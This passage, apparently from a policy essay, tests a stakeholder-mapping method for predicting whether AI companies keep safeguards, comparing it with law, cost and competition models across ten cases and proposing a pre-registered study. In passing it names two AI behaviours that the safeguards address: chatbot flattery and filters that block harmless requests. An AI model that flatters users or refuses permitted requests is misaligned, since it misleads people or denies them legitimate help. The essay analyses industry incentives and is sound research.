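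Constructive technology assessment, an approach developed mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark, seeks this kind of influence. Schot and Rip's *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* describes it as a shift from assessing the effects of new technologies to broadening the design process, largely through early dialogue with new participants. In such a project, a useful forecast of trouble can turn out wrong because the people who heard it avoided the trouble. The Danish work shows that a researcher can map the groups before a dispute closes, but it does not show how often such maps are right.

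### What simpler explanations predict

A map has to compete with at least four simpler explanations.

| Explanation | A company should keep a safeguard when | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Law and liability | A law requires it, or dropping it would invite lawsuits | The company keeps it where no law applies and nobody is likely to sue |
| Cost and inconvenience | It is cheap and users rarely run into it | The company keeps one that annoys many paying customers |
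| Technical effectiveness | It does its job well in tests | The company drops one that works or releases one that doesn't |
| Competition | Customers pay for it, or rivals must have it too | The company alone keeps a costly one that protects only outsiders |

Law and liability have a good record in other industries. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drug makers, who also compete to reach the market first, rarely race to the bottom on safety because regulators can reject a drug, injured patients can sue, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with proven safety. The paper argues that AI companies lack such constraints, but this is less true now that OpenAI faces lawsuits in several courts and European marking rules apply.

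Liability can also work through insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if governments made AI developers insure against catastrophes, insurers would probably insist on minimum safeguards, though the result would depend heavily on who is liable for what. An analyst could test this prediction by checking whether safeguards become stronger soon after such a law takes effect, and mainly at the companies it covers.

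Technical effectiveness does not easily explain some of the cases already described. Congress abolished the seat-belt interlock although it worked, and OpenAI released a watermark that users can easily remove. Effectiveness may still matter among safeguards that no law requires. To test this, researchers would need to measure each safeguard's effectiveness by the same standard, before the company decides whether to use it.

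### What models of competition predict

Many people expect competition to make companies spend too little on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual reasons. Many of the people AI harms are not customers, and a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence of how well these work in the long term.

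Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, turns the argument into a mathematical model. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company that moves faster has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three hope to gain. Each company therefore gets the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger.

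The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's main scenario, this period lasts 18 months if companies race and 69 months if they are bound by a common rule. The probability of catastrophe is 75% with racing (an assumed input to the model) and 4.1% under the common rule.

Gan then asks why the companies would race so fast. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative danger by 0.083, where 0.01 is roughly a one-percentage-point chance of catastrophe while the total is small. A company that was merely impatient for the reward and indifferent to the other companies' losses would turn down the delay only if it lowered the danger by less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference to the contest for the prize.

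But Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would spend half their computing power on research, as the scenario assumed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that speed, but is not evidence that it is that strong. An analyst who infers a group's leverage from its victory similarly reasons backward from the outcome, although Gan states the assumption and tests other values.

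In the model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so a voluntary promise to pause achieves little unless it binds every company. This is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. The model implies much less about filters, because it holds each company's safety effort fixed.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model implies that the accord will not slow the AI race. Anthropic's pause in November does not refute this forecast, because the pause covers only the general release of new models.

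*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about some companies when the risk is everyday accidents. In its model, one developer supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals. It ignores the rivals' losses, so it generally spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

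The developer may spend too little on safety because its work benefits every agency, but the fees it negotiates with them reflect only part of that benefit. Tsoy's model therefore suggests that business buyers will add and keep safeguards against embarrassing mistakes, and that the developer will leave some of that work to them. The model leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that spending more on safety never makes the AI less useful, so it can't represent a filter that blocks harmless requests, the kind of safeguard users complain about most.

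The predicted effect of competition on safety depends on whether the harm falls on the paying customer and whether one company's caution helps its competitors. "Competition weakens safety" is therefore too crude to serve as an alternative explanation to the map.

### Scoring ten safeguards in hindsight

The table uses the cases already described to make a rough comparison between the map and two rules that anyone could apply quickly. The law rule predicts that a company will keep a safeguard only if the law requires it, and the notice rule predicts that a company will keep one only if users barely notice it.

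This test is retrospective, and no published study has scored these cases. Whoever made the map's predictions tried to use only what was public at the start of each window, but already knew the results. A safeguard counts as "kept" only if it is at least as strong as before for the customers named in the row. Otherwise it counts as "not kept", even if a replacement may protect people just as well. Question marks show doubtful outcomes, and ticks and crosses show right and wrong predictions.

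| Safeguard and window | Outcome | Map | Law rule | Notice rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in ChatGPT's text in the EU, August 2024 to December 2026 | Kept? | Kept ✓ | Kept ✓ | Kept ✓ |
| Limits on flattery in ChatGPT's default model, August 2025 to December 2026 | Kept | Kept ✓ | Not kept ✗ | Not kept ✗ |
| OpenAI's broad, flat refusals, 2025 to 2026 | Not kept? | Not kept ✓ | Not kept ✓ | Not kept ✓ |
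| Frequent approval prompts in coding agents, 2025 to 2026 | Not kept? | Not kept ✓ | Not kept ✓ | Not kept ✓ |
| ChatGPT's restrictions for under-18s, August 2025 to December 2026 | Kept | Kept ✓ | Not kept ✗ | Kept ✓ |
| Grok's blocks on sexualised images in the EU, January to December 2026 | Kept? | Kept ✓ | Kept ✓ | Kept ✓ |
| Claude Fable's biology and cybersecurity filters, June to December 2026 | Kept | Kept ✓ | Not kept ✗ | Kept ✓ |
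| Anthropic's two limits on military use, January to December 2026 | Kept | Not kept ✗ | Not kept ✗ | Kept ✓ |
| Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause, September 2023 to December 2026 | Not kept | Kept ✗ | Not kept ✓ | Kept ✗ |
| Meta's public documentation of its models, 2024 to 2025 | Not kept? | Not kept ✓ | Not kept ✓ | Kept ✗ |
| Total right | | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The map does better, but predicting "kept" every time would also get six cases right.

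Five of the outcomes are doubtful. The watermark counts as kept only if OpenAI completed its European rollout. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers instead of many flat refusals, but it is unclear how much protection this preserves. Developers of coding agents have made approval prompts less frequent, in some products because a sealed-off workspace provides some of the protection. Meta's transparency score fell, but the test had also become harder.

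The entry for Grok is the weakest, because it assumes that xAI is obeying a ban that took effect only on 2 December. All three predictions count as correct there, although nobody has checked the result. If all five doubtful outcomes were wrong, the map's score would fall from eight to three, and the law rule's from six to one. The notice rule would lose four correct answers and gain one, leaving it with four.

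The predictions also involve judgement. An analyst in August 2024 would have got the watermark right only by including European regulators on the map. Fable's filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, which most customers might barely notice but a security researcher would find maddening. The law rule missed the age restrictions, but it gets them right, and perhaps the limits on flattery too, if we count the threat of a lawsuit as law. That would give it eight correct predictions, the same as the map, but a fair test can't allow us to stretch the rule after seeing the answers.

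The map got two predictions wrong. It predicted that a powerful customer would get its way over military use, and that the promise to pause would survive because no customer objected to it. The law rule was right about the promise, but only because it predicts that a company will abandon everything the law does not require. Gan's model explains the outcome better because it includes pressure from rivals, which the map left out.

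### Why ten cases settle little

Suppose a method has no insight and simply has a 60% chance of being right about each safeguard. We can calculate how often it would do as well as the map did:

- exactly eight right: 45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 12.1%
- exactly nine right: 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 4.0%
- all ten right: 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

These add up to about 17%, so a score of eight is weak evidence that the map predicts better than chance, even if every coding is correct.

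The comparison with the notice rule is even weaker. The map and the rule gave different predictions for only three safeguards: the limits on flattery, the military limits and Meta's documentation. The map was right about two of them, but random guessing would get at least two right half the time.

The result also depends on which cases are chosen. The table uses the two military limits that Anthropic refused to remove. It could equally have used the broader bans on military use that Anthropic and three other developers had reversed. A map would probably have predicted that reversal, because a large customer wanted it and few others objected. With that case instead, the map scores nine out of ten, the notice rule scores six, and only five of the ten safeguards count as kept. A method that is right half the time would score nine or more only about 1% of the time, so swapping one case makes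 an unremarkable result look impressive.

The calculation also treats the ten cases as independent, but OpenAI accounts for four of them and Anthropic for three, so one chief executive's preferences can determine several outcomes. Nearly all the safeguards are in the sample because someone argued about them in public. Pinch and Bijker point to how little research covered failed innovations, citing a count of only nine articles in 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture*. A study of AI safeguards has a different potential gap, which is the filters and settings that no reporter or customer mentions.

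### A larger test, registered in advance

A better test would start with a list of every safeguard that the leading companies describe on a given day in their safety reports, terms of service and product settings. Researchers would draw a random sample from the list, so that dull safeguards had the same chance of selection as famous ones. They would then pre-register the study by filing its methods and predictions with a public archive before the results exist.

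Researchers would need a sample of about 200 safeguards if the map and the notice rule disagree about three in ten, as they did above, and the map is right in two thirds of those disagreements. That sample would contain about 60 disagreements, enough for a four-in-five chance of a result that would occur by luck less than 5% of the time. They would need more safeguards if many belonged to the same few companies.

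Two teams should each map every safeguard without seeing the other's work. If they often disagree about which groups matter or how much leverage each has, a good score may come more from one team's skill than from the method. A third team would apply the simple rules, using definitions fixed in advance. "The law demands it" could mean that a statute in force on the cut-off date names the measure, and "users barely notice it" could mean that it interrupts fewer than one session in a hundred.

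A fourth group would forecast the same outcomes without drawing a map. People who follow the industry may already know most of what a map would show, and their forecasts would be harder to beat than a rule's.

After a year, testers who had not seen the predictions would code the outcomes. They would test filters and refusals by sending each product the same harmful and harmless requests as at the start, and check published promises by comparing the new wording with the original. Doubtful cases would go to a second coder, and the researchers would report the scores with and without those cases.

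The predictions should stay sealed until the year is over. If a company read a prediction that it would quietly weaken a filter, it might keep the filter to avoid embarrassment, and the researchers would have become participants, as Elle and colleagues warn. Registries can keep a dated copy private and release it later, so the researchers can prove when they made the predictions without revealing them to the companies early.

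The researchers should also score a reduced version of the map that records whether each group supports the safeguard and how much leverage the group has, but not what the safeguard means to it. For ChatGPT's flattery, this version would show that some users supported the limits and others opposed them, but not that one group wanted a tool and the other a companion. If the reduced map predicted as well as the full map, the meanings would have added nothing to the forecasts, even though they are what distinguishes SCOT from a count of supporters and opponents.
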